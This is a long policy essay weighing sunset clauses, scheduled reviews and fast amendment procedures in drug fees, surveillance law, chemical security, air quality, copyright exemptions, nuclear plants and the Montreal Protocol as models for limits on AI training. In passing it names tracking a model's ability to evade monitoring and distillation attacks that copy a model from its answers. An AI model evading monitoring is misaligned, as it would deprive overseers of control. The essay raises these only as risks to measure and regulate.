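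Davidmanheim's own objection is easier to fix. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. A passage with a total loss of 700 has a loss per token of 0.70 if split into 1,000 tokens but 0.54 if split into 1,300, although the text is no easier to predict. A limit on loss per token would therefore bind Anthropic earlier. Developers could instead divide the total loss by the number of characters and test every model on the same secret passages, which an outside body would have to keep out of everyone's training data.

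Kaplan proposes tracking three things besides loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These reflect the danger more directly but are harder to measure, and they would bring back the problem of ambiguous thresholds that Anthropic reported in February. Neither company has said how to turn its measures into a binding limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Until a contract or a statute settles those points, any company that adopts a perplexity limit can drop it as easily as Anthropic dropped its pause.

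## Have sunset clauses worked for other technologies?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose when to reconsider their promises. A sunset clause sets that time in advance by giving a law an end date. Supporters expect it to force a decision on a rule that legislators would otherwise leave alone, bring new evidence to that decision, and remove rules that nobody will defend. The 180-day email rule is the kind of law that a sunset clause should have forced legislators to reconsider. Four American laws with end dates show how often sunset clauses do these things.

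### Drug-review fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. By 1992 it had long backlogs, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which lets the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the agency commits to performance goals, such as review deadlines, in a "commitment letter". Each version of the law lasts five years. Congress renewed it about seven weeks late in 1997 and on time in 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022. The 2017 bill passed the Senate by 94 to 1.

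The renewals have changed the rules as well as extended them. At first the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, but Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002. Two years later Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Congress used the 2007 renewal to let the FDA order safety studies and label changes after approval. The 2012 renewal added a faster route to approval for unusually promising drugs, and fees for generic drugs.

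Congress meets these deadlines because a long lapse would mean layoffs for FDA reviewers and delays for companies and patients, since fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. In September 2007 the agency was preparing layoff notices when Congress acted, ten days before the deadline. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the renewal "must pass" legislation, which is why people who want other reforms try to attach them to it.

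The FDA also began preparing early for the renewal due by September 30, 2027. It held its first public meeting in July 2025, according to its *PDUFA VIII* page. It published the draft commitment letter on August 14, 2026, and took comments until October 16, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). So Congress will have a finished proposal months before it votes.

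The drawback of the long preparation is that the terms will apply until September 2032, about seven years after the talks began. Drug review changes slowly enough to tolerate that. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, a limit on it set on the same schedule could be wrong by a factor of 50,000. A hard deadline can also lead lawmakers to set reforms aside. In 2022 Congress dropped most of the proposed policy changes to renew the fees on the last possible day, then passed several of them in December.

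### Surveillance under section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. A special court approves the program's procedures for up to a year at a time, so the agencies don't need an order for each target. They also pick up the messages of Americans who write to those targets. The longest-running dispute is over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for those Americans' messages.

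Congress has put an end date in every renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act since 2008 and generally used the renewals to amend the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

| Date | House vote | Senate vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | 293–129 | 69–28 | Enacted, to end of 2012 |
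| December 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | Renewed to end of 2017, no reforms |
| January 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | Renewed to end of 2023, with some limits on FBI searches |
| April 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | Renewed for two years, with more limits and a wider range of companies covered |
| June 2026 | 198–218 | procedural vote failed | Lapsed on June 12 |

A sunset clause can force a decision, but it cannot produce evidence that an agency is able to keep secret. The 2012 vote brought out little new evidence. Senators had asked how many Americans' communications the program collected, and the agencies would not give an estimate. Six months after the renewal, Edward Snowden's leaks gave the public its first detailed account of the program.

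By 2024 Congress knew much more, including that the FBI had often broken its own search rules. The renewal put the FBI's approval procedures into law and required annual training, but an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The sunset accounts for only part of the drop. The FBI had begun to tighten its procedures before the vote, though the approaching deadline gave it good reason to.

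The 2026 deadline worked much less well. Congress passed two short extensions that spring. The Brennan Center, which favors a warrant requirement, complains that congressional leaders kept offering bills that nobody could amend, and that the program's supporters pressured members to accept them by warning that it would "go dark". Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, and the House vote on extending section 702 came to depend largely on that appointment instead of the surveillance rules it was supposed to settle. Democrats who had long supported section 702 refused to extend it while the appointment stood, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and 19 Republicans also voted no.

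Collection continued anyway, because the court had approved the program for another year in March and the law lets existing orders run until they expire. Roll Call quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warning that nobody had tested this arrangement in court. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) cites a close precedent, a 2008 ruling by the surveillance court that orders issued under an earlier, expired surveillance law still bound the companies that had received them.

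The grace period prevented a sudden loss of intelligence, as intended, but it also weakened the deadline. Almost six months after the lapse, Congress still has not decided what to do. Supporters hope to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, but more than 25 civil society groups object that this would avoid a proper debate. Congress should face pressure again by March 17, 2027, when the court's approval expires by the Brennan Center's calculation. After that, the agencies would generally need an individual order for each target, and they had about 350,000 targets in 2025.

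A sunset clause in a related surveillance law ended an obsolete power. In 2015 Congress replaced the bulk collection of Americans' phone records with a narrower program that had an end date. The National Security Agency shut the new program down in early 2019 after repeated technical problems. The government's privacy oversight board then reported that the program had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. The legal authority expired in March 2020, although the administration had asked to keep it. Other powers that the FBI still used also expired because they had the same end date.

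### Chemical plants

The Department of Homeland Security began requiring chemical plants that terrorists might target to meet security standards in 2007. The program, called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, covered about 3,200 high-risk sites by 2023. Congress had renewed it several times, once for only about three months.

On July 25, 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program for two years. With a recess about to begin, the Senate could pass the bill in time only if no senator objected. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, and the program ended on July 28. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) quotes Paul's argument that the rules burdened business and duplicated other programs. A 2021 GAO review partly supported the claim of duplication,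 finding some duplicate requirements in six of the eight other programs it examined. GAO also found gaps in coverage, however, and amending the program was the remedy for both problems.

The chemical industry wanted to keep the rules and warned of the risks of a lapse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the program, had been planning to strengthen its physical and cybersecurity standards. The sunset ended widely supported rules and stopped the planned update.

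Congress has not restored the program more than three years after it ended. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that the program had been checking about 500,000 people against the terrorist watchlist when it ended. Plant owners cannot run these checks themselves because the government keeps the list. The agency had been vetting about 300 new names a day. If hiring continued at that rate, about 370,000 people have since gained access to dangerous chemicals without the check, though some of them will be the same workers moving between sites. The vetting had cost the agency about $500,000 a year.

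Nobody knows how much less secure the plants have become. The agency told GAO that it had not assessed the effects, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that auditors could readily use. Staff cuts in 2025 make the effect of the lapse even harder to isolate, since the number of people working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year. The sunset led to the loss of some of the evidence it was supposed to produce about whether the rule was worth having.

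### Sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or one another. Congress set it to expire after ten years. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, on the eve of a government shutdown, and was revived in November by the law that reopened the government. It has lapsed twice, according to the news site Bureaucracy Times. The latest stopgap funding law, which runs to December 11, 2026, temporarily extends it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

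Paul, who by then chaired the Senate committee responsible for the law, was again the obstacle. He wants a long renewal to include an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). That is a serious but separate issue. Business groups want a ten-year renewal in the defense bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

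The lapses seem to have done little immediate damage. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from joining. This is one person's impression, but Daniel is well placed to notice a collapse, and his interest in a long renewal gave him a reason to report one. It is also plausible, because companies that already share have contracts, habits and colleagues at other firms, and they could expect Congress to restore the protection. Legal protection was never sufficient by itself. The Homeland Security inspector general found in 2024 that sharing through the government's automated system had fallen 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the law was fully in force.

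The larger loss is that Congress has not updated the law. Daniel thinks its 2015 definitions arguably cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but that the law should now mention threats such as distillation attacks, which copy a model using its answers. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a renewal with some changes in 2025, but the House has not voted on it. A stopgap only moves the expiration date, so Congress has faced several deadlines since September 2025 without revising the definitions.

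### What the research finds

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, mainly for boards that license occupations, and about 35 states copied it within five years. The political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed their experience in 1990 and found that about a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took legislators and their staff a great deal of time, and the agencies that closed were mostly minor.

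Licensing boards are a good test because economists have long suspected that many protect incumbents more than customers. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons searched state records for occupations that had lost their licensing requirement and in 2015 reported only eight cases in forty years. Some states later brought the license back. Reviewers often recommended ending a board, but its members turned up to defend it and their customers did not. Removing a license requirement can also be a mistake. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1983 and restored the license only in 2024, after investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at one funeral home.

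Texas has had more success. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, created in 1977, has ten legislators, two members of the public and a permanent staff. It examines most state agencies about every twelve years, holds hearings and drafts a bill for each. The legislature has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged roughly 50 more into others. These counts have no comparison group, and other states close agencies without a sunset law, but they suggest that the staff matters at least as much as the deadline.

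The legal scholar Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) is the standard defense of laws with end dates. It draws on history and political economy and does not compare outcomes statistically. The article shows that legislatures have passed temporary laws for centuries and argues that these laws suit newly recognized risks, because legislators can act early, learn, and decide again with better information. It also argues that temporary laws shift power from the executive to the legislature, since an agency that needs its authority renewed has to answer legislators' questions. The FBI's behavior before the 2024 vote fits this well. Gersen's defense assumes that legislators do decide again, which did not happen in the chemical case.

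### What separates success from lapse

| Law | Who loses if it ends | Who prepares the evidence | Is a vote assured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug fees | FDA, companies and patients, at once | FDA, on a fixed schedule | In practice |
| Section 702 | Intelligence agencies, after up to a year | Oversight bodies, working partly in secret | No |
| Chemical security | People near plants, and the agency | Nobody on a schedule | No |
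| Cyber threat sharing | Companies that share | Nobody on a schedule | No |
| Texas agencies | The agency and the people it serves | The commission's staff | Usually |

For a sunset clause to lead to renewal, a lapse has to hurt the people who can block it. Many people stood to lose when the chemical rules ended, but the senator who objected was not one of them. A senator who blocked renewal of the drug fees would soon hear from patients, companies and the FDA. Lawmakers can create this pressure deliberately by setting the same end date for two provisions that different sides value, as the draft Great American AI Act would do with its audits and its suspension of state laws.

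The two sides also have to disagree about what the rule should contain, or renewal becomes automatic. Congress created the research tax credit in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it sixteen times, and made it permanent in 2015. Companies wanted the credit, and the taxpayers who paid for it were not organized. The stopgap law that DiMolfetta describes is a smaller example of the same habit. It also extended the Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge fees for reviewing chemicals (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). Few members of Congress probably considered either program before they voted to keep the government open.

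A sunset clause needs a body responsible for producing evidence on time. The FDA and the Texas commission both start work more than a year before the deadline. An independent privacy board reported on Section 702 before the 2024 vote, but President Trump dismissed three of its members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum.

None of the four federal laws guaranteed a vote. Congress has guaranteed votes on trade agreements by requiring each chamber to vote within a set number of days, without amendments. Either chamber can later change its own rules, so the guarantee lasts only as long as the majority is willing to keep it. Even in Texas, a 2017 dispute over unrelated bills, including one on which bathrooms transgender people could use, blocked the routine extension of the state's medical board. The governor had to call a special session to save the board.

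### A new opening for lobbyists

Critics often object that sunsets let a company that lost the argument over a rule reopen it every few years, on a date known well in advance. Legislators may like this, because a group whose benefit keeps coming up for renewal has to stay engaged with them and keep donating.

The drug fees give the objection some support. The FDA negotiates the terms with the companies it regulates, and the trade group BIO describes itself as "a lead industry negotiator" for the next agreement. Consumer groups met with the FDA separately. At their April 2026 meeting, the FDA gave an overview of the proposed agreement, and the groups raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data. But the renewals have also corrected the industry's early advantages, since Congress used them to let the FDA spend fees on safety monitoring.

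Lobbyists work on permanent laws too, and those who like the existing rule only have to prevent a vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission could preserve the existing rule on old email by keeping reform from reaching the President, without winning the argument. A sunset gives that advantage to whoever wants the rule gone. An interest group should also pay less for a benefit that lasts five years than for a permanent one, so more frequent lobbying need not mean more lobbying in total.

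The chemical security and threat-sharing laws lapsed because a single senator blocked renewal in each case, not because of industry lobbying. The affected companies had asked Congress to renew both laws, one of which protects them from lawsuits. By contrast, the best-funded opponents of a law that makes AI developers pay for audits or delay a release would get what they want if Congress let it expire.

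## Have scheduled reviews worked for other technologies?

The chemical-security program ended because the Senate did nothing. Under a review clause, officials are supposed to re-examine a rule on a schedule, but the rule stays in force unchanged if they do so late or not at all. This prevents a sudden loss of protection, but it also means that nobody has to act. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on such clauses.

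### Five programs out of 32

American presidents have told agencies to re-examine old rules since the 1970s. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined how often agencies did so. It started with President George H. W. Bush's 1992 order giving every agency 90 days to review its regulations, the only such campaign with a public record of results. A summary of reports from nearly 40 agencies yielded eleven candidate cases. Lawyers and officials suggested twelve more, and nine government-wide initiatives brought the total to 32.

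McCray and colleagues first dropped every initiative that an agency had not carried out or that had changed only paperwork. This removed more than half, including six promises of reviews every two, three or five years that they could not confirm anyone had kept. To count as planned adaptation, the rest had to combine a prior commitment to reconsider a policy with an organized effort to gather new evidence for that decision. Some agencies had changed rules without learning anything new. The highway safety agency had published a series of studies of its own rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

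Five programs passed: air-quality standards, aircraft safety, the monitoring of drugs already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Agencies understandably didn't want more of them, because a rule that may soon be relaxed is hard to enforce, reversing a rule looks weak, and reviews take money from new work. More surprisingly, the losers of fights over rules don't demand reviews. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a bad rule to a changing one, and that public-interest groups expect to be at a disadvantage if they have to contest the same rule repeatedly.

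Agencies did not set up these programs; Congress, for example, imposed the air-quality reviews. In all five, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule. The survey is good evidence that planned adaptation is rare, but it did not measure whether the five programs produced better rules. Some of the programs were already weakening. Experts reviewed the human nutrition standards about every five years until the National Institutes of Health stopped providing core funding in 1995. After that, a review had to wait until enough sponsors agreed to pay for it.

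### Air-quality standards

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit six common pollutants. In 1977, Congress added a review requirement as a last-minute detail while reconciling the House and Senate bills. The EPA had to complete a "thorough review" of the science and the limits by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, and make any appropriate revisions.

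*Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021) describes how the EPA reviews its air pollution limits. EPA scientists compile the latest research, and an independent panel, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, checks their work. Agency staff then set out the options, and the EPA's administrator, a political appointee, chooses among them. The limits have to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the administrator may not consider cost when setting them.

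The reviews have changed what the EPA measures as well as how much it allows. According to EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*, the 1971 limit on soot and dust counted all suspended particles. In 1987 the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometers across, and in 1997 it added limits for those under 2.5, because research had linked the smaller ones most strongly to disease. American export officials, who had no scheduled review to prompt them, took about ten years to replace a discredited unit of computer performance.

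Congress helped by giving the EPA much more money for particle research than the agency had requested, and a ten-year program focused the research on the coming reviews. The expense was justified because, by the estimates McCray and colleagues cite, particle limits accounted for about two-thirds of the benefits of all federal regulation.

The EPA has rarely reviewed its air quality standards on time. Its first revision of the particle standards after the 1980 deadline came in 1987, more than six years late. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* lists turnover among EPA administrators as one cause of delay. The latest round was not much better, judging by dates in Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026).

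| Pollutant (health standard) | Last revised on schedule or after a late review | Next review finished | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 2015 | 2020 | 5 |
| Fine particles | 2012 | 2020 | 8 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 | 8 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 2010 | 2018 | 8 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 2010 | 2019 | 9 |
| Carbon monoxide | never; kept in 2011 | not by April 2026 | over 14 |

The five finished reviews took an average of 7.6 years, about 50% longer than Congress intended. The EPA kept the existing health standard each time, although it had revised all five in the previous round. The second round shows that a review doesn't always lead to a revised rule. It doesn't prove that the reviews had stopped working, since keeping a standard can be the right decision.

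### Lawsuits and science advisers

Many of these reviews happened only because someone sued. When the EPA misses a deadline, anyone may ask a court to enforce it, and the court can set a date but can't dictate the result. The EPA's *Consent Decree Establishing Schedule for Final ISA, and Proposed and Final Rulemakings* (2017) set the timetable for the nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide reviews, which the agency finished in 2018 and 2019.

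Yeatman (2014), writing from a free-market position, objects that the EPA has far more duties with deadlines than it has the resources to perform, and that national environmental groups file nearly all the deadline suits. If so, plaintiffs decide which overdue duty the agency performs first. The objection has some merit, but without court orders the agency would often not have done the reviews at all.

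A stronger objection is that a legal deadline works only while someone with the right to sue also trusts the official who will decide. Jenner & Block reports that in April 2026 the reviews of ozone, lead, carbon monoxide and the two gases were all overdue, yet nobody had sued to force one. Environmental groups did not want the Trump administration to conduct the reviews because they expected to dislike the outcome.

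The science advisers don't make the decision, but their advice makes a poor decision easier to challenge. In 2006 the EPA rejected their advice to tighten the annual limit on fine particles, according to a campaigners' press release on Common Dreams (2011). A federal court sent the decision back in 2009, and the agency lowered the limit from 15 to 12 micrograms per cubic meter in 2012. But the advisers' independence is fragile. New administrations dismissed the whole committee in 2021 and again in 2025, and the EPA was asking for nominees that May, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*.

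The EPA made its most recent change to a health standard outside the five-year review schedule. In 2020 it kept the limit at 12 micrograms. Under President Biden it reconsidered that decision early, and in February 2024 it cut the limit to 9. Twenty-four states and several industry groups sued, and in November 2025 the agency, by then under President Trump, asked the court to strike down its own rule. The court refused on June 26, 2026, Utility Dive reports. The court also held that an early revision doesn't need the "thorough review" required on the five-year schedule, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes*.

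That ruling lets the EPA respond quickly to new science. It presumably also lets a later administrator loosen a limit without waiting for a full review, though the courts would still expect good reasons. A revised limit has little effect until officials apply it. The EPA had two years to decide which areas violate the new limit. It missed that deadline too, and health and environmental groups sued in April 2026.

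### Exemptions from the ban on bypassing copy protection

Congress used a different design in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The act bans people from bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD or the software lock on a tractor. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, decides which users to exempt for the next three years. If nobody acts, the exemptions end and the ban remains, so a missed review hurts the users who rely on them.

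The Librarian has kept closely to the schedule. The first exemptions came in October 2000 and the ninth set in October 2024, an average interval of three years. One round, in 2010, was late, and the Librarian extended the old exemptions until it was finished.

Users seeking an exemption must show that the ban on circumventing access controls is hurting, or is likely to hurt, their ability to make lawful use of a type of work. Until 2018 they had to prove this in every round, even for an exemption nobody opposed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains the simpler procedure the office now uses. Someone with personal knowledge swears, usually in a paragraph or two, that the need continues and that no important fact has changed. The office recommends renewal unless an opponent produces evidence of a new legal or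 factual development.

The 2024 round drew 37 petitions for renewal and 11 for new or wider exemptions, according to the law firm Finnegan. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that by October 2023 the Copyright Office intended to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions. The procedure lets the office spend more of its effort on contested questions, but it also makes it easy to renew an exemption that nobody has examined closely for years.

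The evidence rule can produce bad results. In 2012 the Librarian stopped exempting people who unlocked newly bought phones to use them with another carrier, after finding that unlocked phones were widely available. More than 100,000 people signed a petition in protest, and in 2014 Congress restored the exemption by statute. In 2024 the office turned down an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog. It was not persuaded that the ban hindered the researchers, rather than AI companies' control of their own platforms.

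Each round is slow for a fast-moving technology. The ninth opened in June 2023 and ended sixteen months later. Petitions for the tenth closed on August 24, 2026, and new exemptions should take effect in October 2027. Researchers who discovered a day after the deadline that they needed an exemption would have to wait for the eleventh round, which should end in October 2030, more than four years later.

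The Librarian can grant exemptions from the act's ban on bypassing locks, but not from its ban on selling tools that bypass them. A farmer may therefore have the right to bypass the lock on a tractor's software but no lawful way to buy a program that does it.

### Nuclear plants

European nuclear plants go through a full safety review at least every ten years. A 2014 EU directive made this a legal duty, though several countries already required it. The operator compares the plant with its original design and with current standards, using its own inspection records and the experience of other plants, and reports to the national regulator.

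French reactors have no fixed closing date, so the regulator's main chance to demand improvements is the review held every ten years. In 2011 the regulator allowed the country's oldest reactor, at Fessenheim, to run for another ten years only if its owner thickened the concrete base under the reactor by mid-2013, which the owner did. In February 2021 the regulator set conditions for running 32 reactors beyond 40 years, aiming to bring them close to the safety level of the newest French design. That decision came more than a year after the first of the 32 had finished its 40-year inspection, and the reviews of the others were due to run until about 2031.

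If a French review is late, the reactor keeps running under its old conditions, although the regulator can order it to stop. The operator has a strong reason to cooperate because the regulator can make it difficult to keep selling power.

The United States licenses reactors for up to 40 years, which is closer to a sunset clause than to a scheduled review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes the 40-year limit to economic and antitrust considerations, not to how long a reactor can safely last. It can renew a license for 20 years at a time. An owner who applies at least five years before the license expires may keep running the reactor until the commission decides. At Indian Point, near New York City, the owner applied in 2007, one reactor's license expired in 2013, and the commission renewed it only in 2018.

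A renewal review covers less than a European review. It deals mainly with how the owner will manage the aging of parts that workers don't routinely replace, and the rest of the plant's safety rules carry over. The commission covers everything else through continuous inspection and new orders. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, it ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power, regardless of when their licenses expired. To impose a new requirement that goes beyond adequate protection, however, it must usually show that the extra safety is substantial and worth the cost.

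The European review assesses how far an old nuclear plant falls short of today's standards, while the American license renewal checks whether the plant will continue to meet its existing standards. Serious accidents are too rare to show which approach is safer, but the European one is more likely to uncover an outdated assumption in the original design.

### Old rules that affect small businesses

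Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 covers many more rules and has achieved much less. Within ten years of issuing a rule that significantly affects a substantial number of small businesses or other small organizations, an agency must consider whether to keep, change or repeal it. Congress did not define "significant" or "substantial" clearly, which helped agencies conclude that few of their rules qualified.

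GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) examined nine agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews of all kinds between 2001 and 2006. Reviews required by law most often ended in no change, and section 610 reviews rarely led to one. Reviews that agencies began by choice led to action more often. In the government's regulatory agenda for December 2006, the EPA listed 64 changes to existing rules and attributed 63 of them to its own discretion.

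The comparison exaggerates the difference, because an agency usually starts a voluntary review when it already suspects that a rule is wrong. Agencies had chosen most of the rules covered by a later GAO report, also titled *Reexamining Regulations* (2014), which helps explain why it found that almost all completed reviews had led to changes or other action. Some section 610 reviews also had nothing left to fix. The Agriculture Department's marketing service completed eleven without changing a rule, and in nine of them it said it had already amended the rules "numerous times" as its industries changed.

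Other reviews involved little analysis. The Small Business Administration told GAO that it did no further analysis of a rule if the public didn't comment on it, and the outside groups that GAO interviewed rarely knew the reviews were happening. Agencies also lacked data from before a rule took effect, so they couldn't measure what it had done. Staff told Bennear and Wiener that section 610 was largely a box-ticking exercise. In 2021, 41 years after the act, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was still working through its backlog of first reviews and had not begun a second review of any rule.

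A thorough review can reveal flaws in a rule. An OSHA review of its rule on mechanical presses found that nobody had used one part, issued in 1988, because it required a validation that companies had no way to obtain. OSHA was still considering how to fix the rule when GAO reported in 2007. The EU made a similar mistake when it assumed that technical standards for the AI Act would be ready on time.

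In January 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services tried to strengthen its reviews by issuing a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless officials reviewed them about every ten years. The department had roughly 18,000 regulations and estimated that it would have to assess about 3,440 groups of them in the first five years, or nearly three groups every working day. At that pace, officials would have had to review regulations superficially or risk accidentally losing rules that people relied on. Opponents sued in March, and the next administration delayed the rule and then withdrew it.

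### What predicted revision

| Review | Planned interval | Actual record | Who can force it | Did the rules change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-quality standards | 5 years | 7.6 years on average in the latest round | Courts, if someone sues | Five of six in one round, none in the next |
| Copy-protection exemptions | 3 years | 3 years on average | Users, who petition or lose the exemption | Often, but never the ban itself |
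| French reactors | 10 years | Roughly on time, with work continuing for years | The regulator | Yes, plant by plant |
| American reactor licenses | 40 years, then 20 | Up to 5 years late at Indian Point | Owners, who need the license | Mainly the plans for aging parts |
| Section 610 | 10 years | First round unfinished at OSHA after 41 years | Small firms, which seldom sue | Rarely |

Reviews happened when delay hurt someone who could do something about it. Writing an interval into a statute helps, because a court can enforce a date but not the word "periodically". Bennear and Wiener list 23 statutory provisions that set an interval, from one to eight years, and another 23 that leave the timing to the agency. They found that agencies in their sample conducted reviews more regularly when the statute set the interval. But section 610 also sets an interval, and intervals did not produce timely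 reviews without a motivated plaintiff or a benefit that stops when the review is late.

Revision also depended on new evidence. The particle standards changed most while Congress was funding research for the next decision, and French reactors changed because the regulator compared them with newer designs. Section 610 reviewers often had only comments from the public. Evidence was not enough when the decision-maker didn't want to act on it, which is why the choice of administrator affected the air standards so much.

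Nobody seems to have chosen the review intervals carefully. Bennear and Wiener found that statutes typically give no reason for requiring a review every five years rather than every eight. They argue that reviews should come more often where knowledge changes quickly and less often where reviews are expensive or people need stability. An agency's capacity matters as much as the schedule. The EPA's staff found the five-year cycle more manageable after they replaced periodic bursts of work with permanent teams that follow the science continuously, though the agency still missed its deadlines.

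An air-quality standard can remain useful despite a late review, but the same delay would ruin a fixed limit on training compute. The most recent air-quality reviews were an average of 2.6 years late. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a delay that long would multiply by about 50 the drift that the limit had accumulated over the planned five years.

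## Have automatic triggers and fast amendment procedures worked?

Triggers and fast amendment procedures depend less on the calendar than scheduled reviews, which start on a set date whether or not anything has changed and often finish late. A trigger changes people's duties when a stated event or measurement occurs. A fast amendment procedure lets a body change a rule's technical terms without a new statute or new ratifications, as the EU's delegated acts do. In the drift formula, D = g^(T+R), a trigger replaces the review interval T with the time it takes to notice the event, and a fast procedure shortens the revision time R.

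AI policy provides little evidence on whether automatic triggers or fast amendment procedures work. The EU rejected a trigger for its high-risk rules, and AI companies' safety triggers were first set off in 2025. Regulators of refrigerants, ships, food and banks have used these mechanisms for much longer.

### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which filters out harmful ultraviolet light. They expected the science to advance. According to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012), a history by the UN's environment program, they could agree to control only eight chemicals. They promised to halve chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, but only to freeze halons, which were used to put out fires.

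The parties can change the protocol by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment changes the size or timing of the cuts for a chemical already on the list. The original text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* required the treaty's administrators to circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that would decide on it. If the parties could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of total consumption could decide. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the official notice. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it.

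Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol have taken effect much faster than amendments. The first adjustments, agreed on June 29, 1990, took effect on March 7, 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Most of those agreed in December 1995 applied to all parties by the following August, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments*. In 1997 the parties agreed both adjustments and an amendment at one meeting. The adjustments needed only six months' notice, while the amendment needed 20 ratifications, according to a text in the University of Oregon's treaty database, and did not enter into force until November 1999. The latest amendment, which covers refrigerants that warm the climate, took seven years to negotiate and entered into force in 2019. Ten years after its adoption, 23 of the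 198 parties had still not ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000 in developed countries, and in 1992 they moved that date to 1996 and ended halon production there by 1994. *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, from the US atmospheric agency NOAA, projects that ozone-destroying chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising under the 1987 terms, and even under the 1990 ones, and that it falls in the long run only with the 1992 changes. These projections don't separate the effects of adjustments from those of amendments, because the parties adopted both in 1990 and 1992. An adjustment in 2007 brought forward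 the end of HCFCs, the weaker substitutes for CFCs, by about a decade.

The protocol requires a review of the science, technology and economics at least every four years, and in 1989 the parties set up permanent expert panels for this. The panel members are volunteers from government, industry and civil society, and the technology panel also answers the parties' questions every year. The panels give evidence and advice to the parties, who make the decisions. In 1990 the parties rewrote the voting rule because the consumption test gave too much power to the largest users. They now need majorities among both developed and developing countries. According to UNEP, they had never had to vote as of 2012.

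Adjustments can also loosen a limit. In 2018 the technology panel reported that some users still needed HCFCs to service fire-protection equipment, according to the text of the decision. The parties then allowed that use, along with solvents for making rocket engines and sprays for treating burns, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*.

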